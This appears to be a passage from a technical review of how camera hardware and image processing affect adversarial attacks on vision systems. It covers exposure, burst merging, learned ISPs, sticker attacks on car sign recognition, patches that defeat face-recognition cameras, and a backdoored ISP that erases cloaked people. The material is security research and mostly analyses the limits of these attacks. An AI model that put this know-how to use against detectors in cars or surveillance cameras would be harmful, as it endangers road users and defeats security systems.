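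Nobody seems to have tested an adversarial perturbation on two cameras with different colour filter layouts. The moiré attack of Niu and colleagues samples the picture through a simulated Bayer mosaic and no other layout, so Kühr and colleagues slightly overstate the gap when they write that no attack or defence considers the colour filter array. They also criticise earlier experiments for using phones and semi-professional cameras instead of automotive hardware, and they have built an open-source testbed in which researchers can change settings on every layer. With such equipment, an experimenter could keep the lens, scene and network fixed and change only the sensor.

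### Exposure, ISO and aperture

One camera can also process the same pattern differently from one picture to the next. The software that controls the ISP commonly uses each picture to set the exposure for later ones, so even a bright area in the scene can change how the camera records the pattern. Wei and colleagues left exposure time, ISO and aperture out of the simulated camera they used for the Camera-Agnostic Patch (CAP).

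*RawVLA* (2026), a paper on robot arms guided by RAW images, simulates exposure by multiplying the sensor signal before the ISP processes it. A change of one exposure value (EV) doubles or halves the signal. Less light also means more noise relative to the signal. Brightening the picture afterwards restores its average brightness but also amplifies the noise.

Suppose a surface sends 1,000 photons to each pixel and a faint printed pattern changes this number by 30. Random variation in photon counts is about the square root of the count, here 32, so the pattern is about as strong as the noise. At 2 EV less exposure, the pixel receives 250 photons, the pattern changes this by 7.5, and the noise is about 16. When the camera brightens the picture fourfold, it restores the pattern to 30 but raises the noise to about 63. A network can still detect the pattern if it is coarse, because averaging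 over an area of 10×10 pixels reduces the noise to about 6, well below 30.

Overexposure is worse for the attacker. With 1 EV more exposure, every reading that was above half the sensor's range reaches the maximum, which erases any pattern in those areas.

The size of a perturbation written into the RAW file does not depend on the light, so if the ISP brightens a dark capture fourfold, a change of 8 becomes 32. But cameras may also denoise dark captures more strongly, which would remove part of that increase. Limited bit depth is a smaller obstacle. Phan and colleagues used a bound of 2,000 on a 16-bit scale, which is about 31 steps on a 10-bit sensor, so rounding would barely affect a perturbation of that strength.

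Aperture mainly affects sharpness. A wide aperture blurs everything outside a narrow range of distances, which removes fine detail from an out-of-focus patch.

No published experiment seems to vary exposure, ISO or aperture one at a time and count how many adversarial perturbations still work. CAP's high success rates show that one patch tolerated the settings in 20 photographs per camera, but not how well it would work at night or on a fast-moving car.

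### Cameras that merge several frames

Phones in their default photo mode capture a burst of frames. As Delbracio and colleagues describe it, the phone chooses a base frame taken close to when the user pressed the shutter, aligns the other frames with it and combines them into one picture. Merging the frames reduces noise and can increase resolution.

If a phone merges eight RAW frames and an attacker alters only one, averaging them equally removes seven eighths of the perturbation's strength. A phone that leaves out the parts of a frame that differ from the other frames could remove the perturbation entirely.

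Altering all eight frames identically does not solve the problem, because a hand-held phone moves slightly between frames. The scene shifts across the sensor while the perturbation stays on the same pixels, so when the phone aligns the scene, it misaligns the copies of the perturbation. If the perturbation is a chessboard pattern that alternately adds and subtracts 8 at neighbouring red sites, a sideways offset of two pixels between two frames puts the positive values of one on the negative values of the other, and they cancel. A uniform change in red would survive. Over many frames with random offsets of about one pixel, merging blurs the perturbation much as a Gaussian with a width of one pixel would, weakening fine stripes far more than coarse ones. An attacker could shift the perturbation to match each frame, but would first have to measure the phone's movement.

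A printed or displayed pattern moves with the scene, so its copies stay aligned, and merging removes some of the noise around it. Patterns that depend on sampling errors are an exception. In the example of a photographed screen, coloured moiré bands repeated every 42 sensor pixels. If the phone moves enough to shift the screen's image by one pixel, the bands shift by about 20. The bright bands in one frame then fall almost exactly on the dark bands in the other, and averaging the two frames nearly erases the bands.

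Some merging methods deliberately use these differences between frames. *Lucas-Kanade Reloaded* (Lecouat, Ponce and Mairal, 2021) uses aliasing, the false patterns caused by coarse sampling, to recover detail from several frames. Each frame samples the scene at slightly different points, so together they contain detail that no single frame does. In one example, the method combined 30 RAW frames from a hand-held Panasonic camera into a picture with four times the resolution. A pattern designed to cause errors in single-frame demosaicing would probably lose much of its effect in such a system, because the other frames supply the missing colour values.

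A camera on a tripod or a wall hardly moves, so its frames contain less extra information and an identical RAW perturbation stays aligned across them. Car sensors often merge frames taken at different exposures so that both dark and bright areas are visible (a high-dynamic-range image). This may help preserve a printed pattern, because an area that is overexposed in one frame can be taken from a shorter exposure. But if the car or the object is moving fast, merging can cause motion artefacts, which could distort the pattern.

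These effects follow from how frame merging works, but nobody seems to have compared the same attack with merging on and off. The phones in the CAP test may well have merged frames, and the patch still worked on them. Large shapes in the scene would be expected to survive merging, though, so this result is weak evidence about finer perturbations.

### ISPs that are neural networks

The assumption of shared stages fails more completely when a camera has no separate demosaicing stage. *ISP meets Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of 27 papers, covers networks that replace some or all of the conventional ISP. One argument for these networks is that errors accumulate across the conventional ISP's sequential stages. *Deep Burst Super-Resolution* (2021) presents a single network that jointly denoises, demosaics and enlarges a RAW burst. It converts each frame into learned features, aligns them, selects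 information from each frame, and turns the result into an RGB picture. Baek and colleagues' network for hexadeca-Bayer sensors also combines these tasks and is designed to run in real time on phones.

A learned ISP has no fixed demosaicing matrix D that it could share with another camera. How a changed sensor reading affects the picture can depend on the surrounding image and, in a burst, on the other frames. If a perturbation survives bilinear demosaicing, a learned ISP may still remove it as noise, or may sharpen it as if it were real detail. Two learned ISPs could still respond similarly if their makers trained them on similar pictures, but the attacker would be relying on similar training instead of a common algorithm.

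Learned ISPs make attacks easier in one respect. They are differentiable, so an attacker who extracts the network's weights can calculate exact gradients without training a proxy. This does not help against cameras the attacker has never examined.

There seems to be no direct test of how well perturbations transfer from a conventional ISP to a learned one. The closest evidence comes from *All You Need is RAW*. The two networks in its defence, one of them a learned ISP, gave almost no protection by themselves once the attacker had their weights. A learned ISP can therefore let perturbations through if the attacker knows it, but the test did not use a camera's own RAW data or an ISP unfamiliar to the attacker.

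In *Neural Invisibility Cloak* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the attacker instead tampers with the learned ISP during training. A malicious supplier trains the network to process ordinary pictures normally, but to erase anyone wearing a cloak with a certain repeated pattern and fill in a plausible background. In a weaker version, the attacker can alter at most 10 per cent of the training data. The manipulated pictures evaded a person detector in 100 per cent of cases and deceived 73 per cent of volunteers. The cloak works because the attacker has trained the network to respond to it, so it should have no such effect on a camera with an untampered ISP. It could work on many camera models if their makers all bought the same compromised network.

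In *ISPCloak*, Zhao and colleagues model an ISP for another purpose, giving AI-generated images the traces of a real camera to evade deepfake detectors.

### Systems behind the camera that the attacker does not know

A pattern that passes through the camera intact still has to fool the network. Phan et al. and Wei et al. computed their attacks from the gradients of the classifier or detector they tested. An attacker targeting a commercial product usually has to compute the pattern on a substitute network and hope it transfers.

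*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial classification system, using altered speed limit signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models and found attacks much less successful. They reproduced three published methods for hiding signs with stickers, all of which had already transferred between networks in physical tests. They computed each pattern on two substitute networks, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then drove the cars past the signs three times per combination, at 5 miles per hour in bright afternoon light.

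Of 30 combinations, two worked every time and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6 per cent between academic networks. The method with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car.

Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is what they call spatial memorisation. Once some cars have detected a sign, they keep it in memory until they pass its position, even if it has been out of view for a minute. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attack with a 90 per cent chance of success at each of ten independent moments succeeds at all ten only 35 per cent of the time. A false sign has to work only once, so changes in exposure are more of a problem for hiding a sign than for creating one. Wang and colleagues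 found that some attacks with earlier success rates of about 50 to 90 per cent dropped to at most 6.6 per cent under a measure that accounts for this memory, even when the attacker knew the network.

The results for the individual cars show that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation.

| Car and sign | Remembers the sign? | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | no | 0 of 6 |
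| Car 2, stop sign | yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |

Both successful attacks were on a car with the memory, and the only car without it resisted every attack. Wang and colleagues did not isolate the ISP either, because every car had its own camera, ISP, network and software. However, results differed even among tests on Car 2, which all used the same camera. One method hid the stop sign when computed on Faster R-CNN but failed when computed on YOLOv5, and another did the reverse. The choice of substitute network must therefore have changed the pattern in a way that decided the outcome.

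With three runs per combination, the estimates are rough. A combination that failed all three times could still have a true success rate of up to about 70 per cent. The 28 failed combinations together are much stronger evidence that these attacks do not generally work on commercial cars.

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, attacked a commercial face-recognition camera with a patch on a phone screen. The aim was to prevent the camera from recognising an enrolled person who holds the phone near their mouth. Since the camera's network was unknown, they computed the patch p on three public face-recognition networks F₁, F₂ and F₃ at once, choosing the patch that

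minimises Σᵢ cos(Fᵢ(A(x, MedianPool(p))), Fᵢ(x)).

Here x is the person's photograph, and A places the patch on the face. Each network turns a face into a list of numbers, and the cosine measures how similar two lists are. The public networks accept only small images, so median pooling shrinks a detailed patch to their resolution by replacing each small area with its median.

Five volunteers each tried five patches per method, five times per patch, for a total of 125 trials per method. The camera failed to identify the person correctly in 48 per cent of trials, and in 56 per cent when the patch was optimised with a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Three earlier attacks, shown on the same kind of screen, caused failures in 24 to 28 per cent of trials. Leonenkova and colleagues report that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not have this effect, so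 the patches did not work merely because the phone covered part of the face.

Leonenkova and colleagues had expected smoothness to matter less on a screen than on paper, but the smoother patch did better on the real camera. The difference is only ten trials out of 125, though it fits the general advantage of coarse patterns. The attack produced these results without a model of an ISP. Because the researchers used one commercial camera and did not vary its processing, their results don't show how many failures were due to the ISP and how many to the unknown network.

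An experiment with a known network shows roughly how much an attack can lose in the camera step alone. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) fools classifiers by placing a few thin, coloured bars over a picture. The method uses the network's confidence scores but not its gradients. It tries random bars and keeps the most effective ones until they cover about 1 or 2 per cent of the picture, then replaces some of them with better ones.

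In digital form, *STROKE* attacks succeeded 99 per cent of the time against ResNet-50, a public classifier. When Gupta and colleagues photographed the altered images with a Google Pixel 7 and gave the photographs to a ResNet-50, the success rate was 46 per cent. The success rate of *IMPACT*, a rival method that uses irregular patches, fell less, from 85 to 52 per cent, overtaking that of *STROKE*. Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar reversal in 2016. *STROKE*'s bars were only one or two pixels wide in the main digital tests, so blur could easily have weakened them.

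The lens, sensor, lighting and resizing could each have contributed to the drop from 99 to 46 per cent, so it does not measure the effect of the ISP alone. The phone was always 20 centimetres from the image and never tilted. Gupta and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and do not report how many photographs they took or how often the classifier misread photographs of unaltered images. They took the photographs with a web application, so the pictures may not have gone through the phone's usual burst processing.

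### What the attacker has to reach

Some of these attacks require access to the camera's internals, whether or not the perturbations transfer. To use the RAW perturbations of Phan and colleagues on a real device, an attacker must get into the camera's software or the connection between its sensor and processor.

Attackers can take full control of some cameras. *aill be watching you*, from the security company HiddenLayer, describes how its researchers did this to a Wyze home security camera, uploaded malicious software through QR codes and attacked the person-detection model on the device. With that much control, a RAW perturbation would be worth the trouble mainly if someone also watches the footage, because the picture would look normal while the detector missed the intruder. Zhu and colleagues assume that cameras do not save RAW readings. If so, investigators would have no unaltered original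 to compare with the recording.

Kühr and colleagues rate the risk of published attacks from 1 to 5 by combining each attack's impact and feasibility, following an automotive security standard. They give the lowest rating to an attack that injects manipulated images into the connection behind the sensor, because it requires several pieces of custom equipment, a team of experts and access from within 10 centimetres. They rate Phan and colleagues' attack at 3, listing its point of entry as the physical world and its range as up to a metre. That description fits the version that uses a monitor in front of the camera better than the one that alters RAW data.

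The moiré attack gets a 4 because it uses standard equipment and has a range of up to 10 metres. This seems too high for the optimised version, which requires writing to the RAW data and which Niu and colleagues did not test on a real camera.

Patches need access only to the scene. Wang and colleagues put stickers on traffic signs, and Leonenkova and colleagues' volunteers brought the patch on a phone. Kühr and colleagues still rate six of the 14 attacks in their physical-world category as low risk, partly because many of the six require specialised equipment or detailed knowledge of the target system. An attacker who can't get into the device usually can't get that knowledge from it, so the pattern has to transfer to both an unfamiliar camera and an unfamiliar network.
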